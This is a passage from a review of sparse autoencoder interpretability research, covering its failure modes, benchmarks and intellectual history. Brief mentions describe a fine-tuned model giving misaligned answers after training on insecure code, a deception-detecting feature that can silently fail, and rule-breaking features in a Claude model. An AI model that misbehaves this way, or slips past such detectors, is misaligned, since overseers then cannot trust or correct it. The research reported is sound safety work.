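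A language model described 100 learned features from each autoencoder, then judged from each description whether marked tokens activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

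A random network can contain readable features because text itself is sparse. Suppose the input vector is x = Dz, where z is a mostly zero list of features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is the same sparse list along new directions. Heap and colleagues also found that a random MLP layer can make its input look sparser than it was. They leave open which of these effects matters more in a random transformer.

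A Pythia model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than it has dimensions, so even a random copy represents more features than dimensions if "this token is *lion*" counts as a feature. But the random copy has had no training that packed the features together to save space. Readable features may therefore be evidence of superposition in the bare sense of having more features than dimensions, but they aren't evidence that networks learn to use it.

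The scores also didn't reflect a difference in how features fired. In the random copies, features mostly fired on one token or a few at every depth, while in the trained models they fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders find something extra in a trained model.

A test with a known answer separates trained networks from random ones much better. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), as described by Shi and colleagues, trained autoencoders on a transformer that predicts chess moves and checked whether the learned features revealed the position on the board. On a scale from 0 to 1, features from the trained network scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, and those from a random network scored 0.01. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the autoencoders recovered real information about the board but missed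 some of it. Heap and colleagues reply that chess may be a special case, since a useful chess concept need not be rare in the way most words are.

### Directions that have learned nothing

A different control keeps the trained network but deliberately weakens the dictionary. An early reason for caution came from a 2021 study of BERT, in which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to look for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction. People found patterns in 80 per cent of the sets for single entries of the activation vector, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, and 14 per cent of the sets of sentences picked at random. Szegedy and colleagues had found much the same in image classifiers in 2013.

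*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applies this idea to modern dictionaries. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the encoder's directions stayed fixed, so chance largely determined what each feature responded to.

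The dictionaries that stayed near their starting points did almost as well as fully trained ones. They explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the fully trained ones, and automated descriptions of their features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. They did as well on a causal test, in which researchers edit a few features to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris.

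These dictionaries are less random than they sound, however. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to that point. That is a strong match, since two unrelated directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the directions couldn't move at all, the explained variance fell to 58 per cent and the causal score fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. Only the test of whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, still gave the same score as full training, 0.70. With tens of thousands of random directions to choose from, one will often match a concept by luck.

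Shi and colleagues note that the rest of each handicapped autoencoder still learned, and that a stricter test does distinguish the handicapped versions from the fully trained ones. Makelov and colleagues (2025) used the task of working out whether Alice or Bob received the snack. They tested whether editing a few features could reproduce the effect of swapping in activations from a different sentence. A dictionary with random fixed directions did markedly worse than trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of the evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

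The language model was the same throughout, so these results are not evidence about how it stores features. They do mean that several popular scores can't be used to support the concept.

### Different runs and different sizes

Conjecture reasoned in 2022 that correct dictionaries should agree with one another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two TopK autoencoders on the same layer of a small Pythia model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same partner.

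Separate training runs shared only 42 per cent of their features, and only 30 per cent for a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Training more dictionaries helped little, since about 35 per cent of the features in one dictionary had no match in any of eight others. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a single run misses readable features that another run would have found.

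The result depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with the older ReLU design, with smaller dictionaries and with longer training. In a separate test with 3,072 features on GPT-2, 94 per cent of the features in one dictionary had a close match in the other. Arora and colleagues had also found largely the same 2,000 atoms in their word vectors from different starting points.

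In a partial defence summarised by Shi and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns, but the regions of the space they jointly occupy do reappear. Two runs may therefore describe the same small region with different sets of directions. If so, the individual features in those regions depend partly on the run, although the information they carry comes from the network.

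In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether the learned features could be a network's basic units, meaning a unique and complete list of parts that can't be divided further. They moved features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionaries had been incomplete. Others increased it because they repeated information the smaller dictionaries already contained.

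They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". With about four active parts per direction, it explained 55 per cent of the variance in 49,152 directions. So learned features can often be broken into smaller units. This doesn't show whether the language model itself uses "Einstein" or the parts, because the second autoencoder was trained only on the first one's weights, not on the language model's behaviour.

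The loss function can reward features that correspond to nothing in the data. Makelov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional data from two clusters, so there were only two features to find. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Feature splitting in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model makes the finer distinctions. The result also removes one hope for the concept, that dictionaries would eventually stop growing at the true number of features.

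### A feature that falls silent

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a failure that is harder to notice. A learned feature can match its concept on every example that activates it, yet stay off in other cases where the concept is plainly present, because a more specific feature activates in its place.

The L1 penalty is enough to cause this. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction w₁ and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction w₂. The word "snake" then has activation vector w₁, and "short" has w₁ + w₂. Both dictionaries below reconstruct the two vectors perfectly.

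| Directions in the dictionary | Strengths for "snake" | Strengths for "short" | L1 penalty for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training prefers the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" feature does not fire on "short".

The same thing happens in Gemma 2 2B. One learned feature tracks words that begin with S quite well but does not activate on "short". A feature for the word itself activates instead, and its direction includes a little of the first-letter direction. Removing this feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Removing it no longer had this effect once the researchers had taken the first-letter part out of its direction, which shows that the feature carried the missing information. Absorption is more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, with average rates of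 up to about 35 per cent in the spelling task.

Absorption is a problem for anyone who uses a feature as a detector. A deception feature might fail to activate on a familiar type of deception that has its own feature, and reading the examples that do activate it would never reveal the gap. Matryoshka training partly fixes this by forcing some features to stay general. According to Shi and colleagues, it cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 in one comparison, but also lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

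This criticism does not apply to the concept of superposition. The table has only two vectors, w₁ and w₂, and they are perpendicular, so absorption can occur without superposition.

### When simpler methods win

If learned features match the concepts a model uses, they should be good for detecting those concepts and for changing the model's behaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested detection under four conditions: few training examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. In these conditions, a classifier that only has to choose among ready-made concepts should do better than one that starts from raw activation vectors. The feature-based classifier did better on some datasets, but on average it did worse than ordinary logistic regression in all four conditions.

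In a benchmark called AxBench, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model judged whether the output expressed the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently. The combined score ranged from 0 to 2.

| Steering method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| A learned one-direction edit to the model | 0.543 |
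| Difference between average activation vectors with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Google DeepMind, which had built Gemma Scope, reached a similar conclusion in a March 2025 report by Smith and colleagues. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* lists the report among the cases where autoencoders underperformed in practical applications.

The poor steering result comes partly from choosing the wrong features. AxBench relied on automatic labels, which can describe what activates a feature without predicting its effect on the model's output. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose the features instead, steering with autoencoders came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning reference, though it remained below prompting. This strengthens the case for the dictionary, but part of its appeal was that nobody had to supply labels.

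Another reply is that these comparisons test sparse autoencoders on the wrong task. Peng and colleagues make this argument in *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts* (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). Yun and colleagues had made the same case for dictionaries over probes in 2021. The benchmarks specified every concept in advance, so they couldn't measure the advantage in discovering unknown ones.

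Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise professions using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. A person then inspected the 67 learned features in a small Pythia model that most affected the classifier's answers, and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group with the worst results rose from 24 to 76 per cent. Switching off 55 random features had no effect. The person needed to know what a profession is, but didn't need any examples in which gender failed to predict profession.

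In Gemma 2 2B, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 18 to 50 per cent, and retraining the classifier afterwards raised it to 93 per cent. A rival method using a few hand-picked keywords reached 87 per cent. Autoencoders therefore do have an advantage, but it depends on the model and on what information the competing methods are given.

Apart from prompting and heavier fine-tuning, the methods that beat the autoencoders in these comparisons mostly find a direction in activation space and read or change the activation vector along it. Their success is evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, but it has no bearing on whether there are more directions than dimensions.

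One practical result bears more directly on superposition. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. Minegishi and colleagues (2026), as described by Shi and colleagues, reasoned that strengthening one feature also strengthens those it overlaps with. They therefore removed the half of a training set that lay closest to toxic features, which reduced misaligned answers in their test from 87 to 57. This worked better than removing random examples and about as well as letting a language model choose what to remove. The overlap between features predicted which data were harmful, which a dictionary's readability alone cannot show.

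### Planted features

In artificial data, researchers know the true features. Conjecture's 2022 tests used twice as many features as dimensions, and the autoencoder recovered them almost completely. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a much harder test, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at a time. Its autoencoders had the right number of features and the right sparsity.

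When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, a variant that fixes the average number of active features instead of the number for each input, recovered three of 3,200. It still explained about two-thirds of the variance, which would be respectable on a real model. When some features were thousands of times more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and three other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. Dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had shown the same bias towards frequent concepts.

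The test is hard because the data had only 100 dimensions. For random directions, a standard estimate from compressed sensing is that decoding 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 2 × 20 × ln(3,200/100), or roughly 140, dimensions, even when the directions are known. But TopK's near-perfect result with equally common features shows that the directions could be found, so the other designs failed in that case because of their own limitations.

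A more realistic generator by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) produces 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and these features form hierarchies and tend to occur together. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had avoided the classic dictionary-learning algorithms partly because these might be "too strong", and tests with the new generator give that worry some support. Autoencoders with a stronger, step-by-step encoder reconstructed the data better but did worse at finding the true features. They had learned to exploit the overlaps between features to reduce reconstruction error.

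In the random networks, the autoencoders produced readable features although the network had learned nothing. These tests show the opposite problem, because most of the autoencoders fail even though superposition is present by construction. The quality of a dictionary therefore can't confirm or refute the superposition hypothesis.

### When could a dictionary be right?

A set of directions is identifiable if no other set explains the data equally well. Earlier work on dictionary learning had shown that identifiability requires strong assumptions. Cui and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a sparse autoencoder's best solution matches the true features only if those features are extremely sparse.

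Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended the analysis to transcoders and other relatives. They assumed that features are directions, that any two overlap only slightly, and that hardly any input has two active at once. The loss then breaks up into a separate term for each feature. For an autoencoder, it is as low as possible exactly when

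wᵢ = D σ(E wᵢ) for every true direction wᵢ

where E is the encoder, σ its activation function and D the decoder. In words, the autoencoder must perfectly reconstruct each feature when that feature is active alone. An encoder whose directions match the true ones comes close, with an error that shrinks as the square of the overlap.

However, meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has found the features. With ReLU and no sparsity penalty, an autoencoder can assign two learned features to each neuron, one for positive values and one for negative values. Because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), it then reconstructs every vector perfectly without separating any features. Picking out the right solution therefore depends on the sparsity constraint, which also causes shrinkage and absorption.

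Training can also get stuck. In an example by Tang and colleagues, only one learned feature can be active at a time, and the same one responds most strongly to two different true features. Its direction settles at a weighted average of the two, while a second learned feature never fires. Small changes to the weights can't fix this. The example explains why Anthropic's crude method of restarting dead features worked. This explanation came three years after the theory of superposition, which gave no reason to expect that restarts would be needed.

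### Features that are not single directions

The failures described so far mostly concerned sparse dictionary learning. Some also led researchers to revise the concept of superposition, and a few of those revisions began with something odd in a learned dictionary.

Engels and colleagues (2024) grouped learned features with similar directions and looked at what each group represented. In GPT-2, the features for days of the week formed a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and the features for months formed another. A single direction can represent how strongly something is present, but a position on a circle takes two numbers, such as cos θ and sin θ. The autoencoder had represented the circle of days with separate features for separate days, which hid their relationship.

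In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the team replaced only the circular part of the activation vector while the model answered questions about dates. This had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer's activation vector, so the model uses information carried by the circle. But the circle may not be a basic unit, because Prieto and colleagues (2026) showed that a network can produce a similar one by compressing twelve one-dimensional features that are correlated in the right way.

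The concept of superposition still applies if features can be planes or curves, since these can overlap just as directions do. But the features become harder to count. A circle of weekdays could count as one feature or seven. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found that dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B use far more directions to represent such shapes than the shapes have dimensions.

Part of the activation vector may not be sparse at all. Gao and colleagues had found that the reconstruction error seemed to approach a floor as dictionaries grew. Engels and colleagues fitted a similar curve to the published dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, with the unexplained share of the variance given by

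0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

for n learned features. This gives about 31 per cent at 16,000 features, 22 per cent at a million and 19 per cent for an infinitely large dictionary. The last figure is an extrapolation. Still, much of the error was predictable from the activation vector itself, which would be strange if it were only noise. One explanation is a dense component that no sparse dictionary would capture, in which case superposition describes only part of what a layer holds.

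Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain in *Projecting Assumptions* why different autoencoders give different results in such cases. After its linear step, an encoder moves the result to the nearest point in a set of allowed codes. ReLU allows any code without negative entries, and TopK also limits the code to at most k nonzero entries. The allowed set determines the shape of the region where a learned feature can be active, and so the kind of concept the feature can match.

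A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, which suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from everything else. TopK keeps only the most active features, and the same number of them for every input. This lets it separate concepts by angle, but it works poorly when some concepts need one dimension and others need several. In experiments by Hindupur and colleagues, autoencoders missed concepts that didn't fit the autoencoders' assumptions. They conclude that an autoencoder "determines what can be seen at all", and they designed a new type, SpaDE, that found some of the missed concepts.

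Sparse autoencoders are designed around an assumption taken from the superposition hypothesis, that features are sparse and one-dimensional. They therefore produce sparse, one-dimensional features whatever the network contains, which weakens the inference from their success to the truth of the hypothesis.

### From features to mechanisms

Parameter decomposition avoids the question of what a feature is by taking apart the network's weights instead of its activation vectors. Dan Braun, who had helped test the sparse autoencoder at Conjecture in 2022, published the first version with colleagues in 2025. They looked for components that are as simple as possible and add up to the trained weights, with only a few needed for any one input. Each component is meant to be a mechanism, something the network does.

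Superposition itself supplied one of the reasons for the change. To find how strongly feature i in one layer influences feature j in the next, a researcher can read the weight matrix W along their directions:

connection = eⱼ · W dᵢ

If features overlap, this number mixes the real connection with interference from all the others. Olah and colleagues showed in 2025 that the two can be similar in size in toy models, so no cut-off separates them. Even a perfect list of features might therefore not reveal how the network computes.

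Braun's method recovered the known mechanisms in toy networks, including ones with features in superposition. A version by Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) needs less compute and uses pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. During training, it switches off random combinations of pieces to find which are needed. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the random combinations with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible, because removing a piece that is irrelevant to an input should be harmless whatever else is missing.

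They applied this version to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. The number of pieces in use stayed between roughly 6,500 and 7,000, whether they allowed half as many pieces as in the main run or four times as many. With transcoders on the same model, the number of features in use rose with dictionary size. Sparse autoencoders never produced such a stable count, but it is a count of mechanisms and doesn't show how many features the model represents.

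Shi and colleagues report that the method does not yet fully meet its own standard. After 320 steps, an adversarial search could still find sets of supposedly irrelevant pieces whose removal drastically changed the model's output. Nobody outside the group has audited the results, and the model is far smaller than those for which dictionaries exist.

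## What participants and citations say drove the work

Because experiments can show whether sparse autoencoders find what the superposition hypothesis predicts but not why researchers built them, the evidence here is the reasons researchers gave and the earlier work they cited. There is plenty of both, but most of it comes from a few people, some of whom had a stake in how this history was told.

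### What researchers said at the time

According to the note on contributions at the end of *Toy Models of Superposition*, Olah suggested the toy model and Nelson Elhage ran the first experiments. Elhage also recognised how much a complete list of features might do for safety, and Tristan Hume pressed Olah on ways to solve superposition. Elhage and colleagues say they took up the subject to understand why some neurons in larger models are cleanly interpretable, and they were already thinking about how to undo superposition before they published.

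Researchers at Conjecture gave the most direct testimony that the concept prompted the instrument. In a comment on the same page, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wrote that the paper's results and "strategic picture" inspired their work on sparse autoencoders. The strategic picture is the paper's discussion of why superposition matters for safety and how one might address it. Their work aimed to address the difficulties listed there in finding an overcomplete set of directions after training.

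The comment is good evidence because they wrote it while their results on a real language model were still inconclusive, and they named the passage they took their problem from. But Anthropic published it alongside its own paper, a setting that encourages generous credit. The comment also explains only why three people took on the problem, not why they chose an autoencoder over K-SVD.

Two months after Conjecture's report, Olah said in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), that the field's impact on safety would "rise or fall" on superposition. He argued, as the toy-models paper had, that nobody can rule out harmful behaviour without a full list of features. The other obstacle was scale, since researchers had explained only tiny circuits. Olah was very worried about superposition but more optimistic about scale. He recommended that his listeners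 study superposition, partly because they could do so without much computing power.

Olah linked superposition to compressed sensing in this talk but did not mention dictionary learning or sparse autoencoders, although Anthropic was already working on them. He may have been keeping quiet about unfinished work. Even so, he was directing people to the problem before he had a solution to recommend publicly.

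He also admitted that he had no compelling definition of a feature. He had in mind something like a fundamental unit of the network's computation, but did not know how to make that precise. In his defence he cited Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue in which mathematics students improve their definitions by finding problems with the old ones. So researchers can organise a good deal of work around a concept before anyone has defined its main term. The vagueness also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because nobody can show that a network has too few features until people agree on what counts as one.

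### Looking back in 2024

In a 2024 interview included in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah described the work after it had succeeded. He said that researchers observed polysemantic neurons and hypothesised superposition, and that if superposition is right, dictionary learning is the principled thing to try. When they trained a sparse autoencoder, interpretable features began to "fall out", which was "not a thing that you would necessarily predict". For a while he had expected to end up explaining why networks were too hard to understand.

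People tend to remember a success as more predictable than it was, so a participant who remembers having doubts deserves some trust. Documents from 2022 support him, since Elhage and colleagues expected a major engineering challenge and Conjecture was surprised by its success on artificial data.

The neat order of the steps is less reliable. Anthropic had first tried to train networks without superposition, which Olah leaves out of his sequence. Elsewhere in the interview, he says that research on sparse networks in general has been disappointing. He suggests that ordinary training may already be searching through large sparse networks and folding the best one into a small dense one, in which case researchers who impose sparsity by hand can't compete. This makes the failure of the alternative look like further support for superposition, but Anthropic's own experiments had pointed to a different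 cause, which is that the usual loss rewards polysemantic neurons.

Olah called the autoencoder's success "non-trivial validation" of linear representations and superposition. But the doubts in 2022 were largely about whether such a simple method could find the features, and other researchers have since found readable features in random networks too. His surprise is therefore better evidence about how the research developed than about whether the hypothesis is true. It shows that the concept gave researchers a reason to try the autoencoder, but no assurance that it would work.

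Olah also defended working from hypotheses that may be false. He took his example from Tom Henighan, a colleague and former physicist. People once thought heat was a fluid called caloric that flowed from hot objects into cold ones. The theory is surprisingly hard to disprove by experiment, and according to Olah, people who believed it developed the first combustion engines. He thinks it helps if some researchers commit to a hypothesis almost irrationally, because otherwise nobody pushes it far enough to learn whether it works.

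A better-documented example is Sadi Carnot, who showed in 1824 that a heat engine's maximum efficiency depends only on the temperatures it works between. Carnot treated heat as a fluid that the engine does not use up, and physicists later abandoned the fluid theory but kept his result. Similarly, steering a model along a direction would still work if networks did not have more features than dimensions, because it requires only that the direction has a meaning. Superposition could likewise have driven the research even if it is false.

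Some participants also described causes other than concepts and instruments. On the same Lex Fridman Podcast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had supported interpretability for three or four years without any commercial application. He said that this attracted recruits and that other companies then started similar teams, in some cases because they did not want to look less responsible. Olah gave much of the credit for the larger dictionaries to engineers and to Henighan, who worked out scaling laws for autoencoders. Money probably also determined who could continue the work on models the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

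### The story as a model for other research

Lauren Greenspan and colleagues use this history as a case study in an appendix to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, from February 2026. They want to bring renormalisation into interpretability. Physicists use this framework to relate descriptions of a system at different scales and decide which details they can ignore. Their plan copies the earlier sequence, with a toy model of renormalisation in place of the toy model of superposition, then a general tool in place of the sparse autoencoder.

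They attribute the original success to a close loop between theory and experiment, ideas borrowed from applied mathematics, quick iteration, clear goals and a tool that scales. They say mainstream interpretability adopted sparse autoencoders "under a year" after the toy-models paper.

Whether that is right depends on where one starts and stops counting.

| Starting point | To Conjecture's report, December 2022 | To *Towards Monosemanticity*, October 2023 | To *Scaling Monosemanticity*, May 2024 |
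|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues on word senses, January 2016 | 6 years 11 months | 7 years 9 months | 8 years 4 months |
| *Zoom In*, March 2020 | 2 years 9 months | 3 years 7 months | 4 years 2 months |
| *Toy Models of Superposition*, September 2022 | 3 months | 1 year 1 month | 1 year 8 months |

Only one of these intervals is shorter than a year, and it ends with a first trial that had not yet worked on a language model. Greenspan and colleagues cite Cunningham's and Bricken's papers for the practical tool. Cunningham's came out in September 2023, a year after the toy models paper, so "under a year" slightly understates the gap.

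The superposition hypothesis had been in print since *Zoom In*, but for two and a half years it prompted little work on decoding networks. That work sped up only after Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a network and described finding the directions as a problem others could work on. This fits the claim that theory led to the tool, but on this reading most of the credit belongs to the demonstration and the clearly stated problem, and less to the idea itself.

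Greenspan and colleagues also describe dictionary learning as the "workhorse" of compressed sensing and say researchers imported the two together. But sparse coding predates compressed sensing by ten years. The case study also omits the activation functions and sparse networks that Anthropic tried first, which makes the development look more direct than it was.

A single success can't show that the approach is good in general. That would require knowing how many other hypotheses had a promising toy model but never produced a tool. Greenspan and colleagues are frank about the tool's weaknesses and take them as reasons to start from a better theory next time.

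### An inheritance from neuroscience

Sharkey gave a different account in June 2025, in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, an essay he labels vague and subjective. He uses terms from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. A paradigm is a field's shared set of concepts, methods and standards. Researchers solve puzzles within it until too many anomalies accumulate. The field then enters a crisis and eventually moves to a new paradigm.

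Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability took nearly all of its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, including the idea that representations can be superposed and the use of sparse coding to analyse them. Other interpretability methods also have counterparts in neuroscience. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel looked for the stimuli that made single neurons fire, much as interpretability researchers look for the images that most activate an artificial neuron. Neuroscientists also switch off parts of the brain by cooling them, which resembles setting an artificial neuron's activation to zero.

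Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves". During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, showing that networks contained any interpretable structure was enough of a contribution. Polysemantic neurons brought that wave to a crisis, which Sharkey finds odd because neuroscientists already knew about mixed selectivity. He blames the field for not importing the relevant ideas sooner. The second wave began in 2022 with the toy models, and the field soon settled on sparse dictionary learning, which he calls an already well-known method.

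By 2025 he thought the second wave was in crisis as well. Its anomalies included feature splitting, absorption, features with several dimensions and the lack of a satisfactory definition of "feature". He describes Google DeepMind's disappointing results of March 2025 as the last straw. Researchers found the first wave's anomaly by looking at neurons, but they found several of the later ones by using autoencoders. The concept of superposition had helped to introduce autoencoders, and results from them were now raising problems for the concept.

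The two accounts are closer than they look. Sharkey writes that the toy-models paper "sparked the search for a practical solution", which agrees with his 2022 comment. He differs from Greenspan and colleagues on how much was new. They see a new theory producing a new tool, whereas he thinks researchers were catching up with what a neighbouring field already had.

If he is right, knowing more neuroscience should have saved years. But when the researcher Adam Shai commented on the essay and asked what followed from it in practice, Sharkey replied that such knowledge might have saved some time but not "a huge amount". The 2021 paper on BERT supports this more modest view. Olshausen, who knew sparse coding as well as anyone, co-wrote it, and no research programme followed.

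Shai objected mainly to Sharkey's proposal for a third wave, which was to decompose a network's weights. He replaced "parameter" with "activation" throughout Sharkey's argument and suggested that the altered version worked about as well for existing methods. Sharkey answered that he had not yet claimed a new wave, but that he expected the approach to make terms such as "feature" less confusing.

Sharkey suggested that some early work, such as a 2013 study by David Sussillo and Omri Barak, went unnoticed because it was so close to neuroscience. As a minor objection, Shai pointed out that the study's method works only on recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier state back in as input, and probably can't work on a standard image classifier. Sharkey accepted this. Researchers may ignore a method they know about because it doesn't suit their problem. That explanation is weaker for sparse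 coding, which Goh had already used on hidden layers in 2016.

Another commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, who has a background in neuroscience, doubted that these ideas belong to neuroscience. Most of them date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when researchers moved freely between psychology, neuroscience and AI. Researchers in every experimental science also switch things off to see what changes. The commenter asked where interpretability would be if computational neuroscience had never existed. The answer is unclear for dictionary learning, because Olshausen and Field developed their method to explain the visual cortex, but K-SVD came from signal processing and the sparse autoencoder from deep learning.

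Another comment asked why the essay left out explainable AI research from outside the field's own circle. The same question applies to most of the testimony. Olah co-wrote *Zoom In*, *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, and gave the talk and the interview. Sharkey helped run Conjecture's test, supervised Cunningham's team, wrote the 2025 essay and now works on the method he hopes will come next. Both are well informed, but neither can say much about why the groups around Faruqui, Arora and Subramanian did not start a similar programme.

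### What the references reveal

Citations are useful evidence because they were written down at a known time. In the first version of *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues wrote that earlier interpretability papers had "speculated" about superposition, citing *Zoom In* and *Softmax Linear Units*, both from their own circle. They knew of two separate origins for the idea: the attempt to explain polysemantic neurons, and work by Brian Cheung and colleagues on storing several complete models in one set of weights.

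On the current web page, Elhage and colleagues give a different history, in which earlier papers "considered" superposition. They name Arora's work on word senses as the earliest reference they know of, credit Goh with extending it to other kinds of vectors, and treat the work on polysemantic neurons as a parallel line of research. They add that assuming something like superposition had already helped people find interpretable structure. In the acknowledgements, they thank Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing out related work the team had missed.

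These edits are better evidence of influence than an ordinary reference list would be. The team says it missed some of the related work when it published, and its first history of the idea included neither Arora nor Goh's essay. The 2016 papers that joined the concept to dictionary learning were therefore probably not an important source for the toy models. This is evidence against simple inheritance, at least of the concept.

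But the team could have heard Goh's argument about capacity in conversation, even without citing it. The first version thanks Goh for detailed feedback, and he had co-written *Zoom In*.

Bricken is a more direct link to neuroscience. He was first author on *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's paper on dictionary learning, and in the same year he published *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* with coauthors including Olshausen, an inventor of sparse coding. This overlap is some of the best evidence for Sharkey's account, although Sharkey's essay doesn't mention it.

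Researchers also disagree about who came first. Elhage and colleagues now name Arora as the first. Sharkey thinks Goh was perhaps the first to write about the hypothesis, and traces the underlying idea to Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper. He also dates its use as an explanation of polysemantic neurons to 2018, two years before *Zoom In*. But *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the 2018 article by Olah's group, did not assume there were more features than neurons.

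Some later papers credit Bricken and colleagues with first proposing dictionary learning for this purpose, but Cunningham's paper came out a few weeks before theirs, Conjecture's report ten months before, and Goh's essay seven years before. The 131 references of *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* include Bricken and Cunningham but not Conjecture's report, Goh, Arora's work on word senses, Yun, or Olshausen and Field. For dictionary learning, the case study cites a 2015 paper on why the problem is computationally intractable. People usually cite the paper they learned a method from, so these references are better evidence of how the method spread than of where it came from.

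Citation counts would have the same bias, and citations in this literature are unusually hard to count. Goh's essay is a web page without a date, and Sharkey had to date it from the change history of its files. Conjecture published its report as a forum post. Counts for Olshausen and Field would be high, but they would include citations from decades of neuroscience and image processing work that has nothing to do with superposition. It would be more useful to read the autoencoder papers from 2022 and 2023 and note why each one cites earlier work.

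### Four general accounts of tools and ideas

Historians, philosophers and scientists have long argued about whether tools or ideas drive science, and their accounts imply different things about this case. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that new tools launch new directions in science much more often than new concepts do. In his view, new concepts let scientists explain old things in new ways, while new tools let them discover new things that need explaining.

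By this standard, the toy models were a concept-driven advance, because they explained polysemantic neurons that researchers already knew about. Feature visualisation and the sparse autoencoder were tool-driven, because they revealed polysemantic neurons and feature splitting before anyone could explain them. Olah's comparison of autoencoders to a telescope that shows more stars as it improves fits Dyson's view. But autoencoders are less consistent than telescopes, since two trained on the same data can share fewer than half their features.

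Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of particle physics, describes theory, experiment and instruments as partly independent traditions that change at different times, so an instrument can outlast a change of theory. Dictionary learning did, as people used it first to model the visual cortex, then to make word vectors more useful, and only later to test superposition. Galison also describes how groups can work together without agreeing on what their shared terms mean. One example is "feature", which Shai complained that people use for a representation or for something a sparse autoencoder has learned, often without saying which.

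The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that experiment need not wait for a theory. The work of Faruqui and colleagues fits this well, because they made word vectors sparse without a theory of why it should work. Hacking also thought that scientists have the best reason to believe in something unobservable, such as an electron, when they can use it to produce effects elsewhere. On this view, steering gives researchers more reason to believe that features are real than any argument about geometry does. By that test, the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a strong case, while the rule-breaking features in Claude Mythos Preview are a weaker one because their effects are less predictable.

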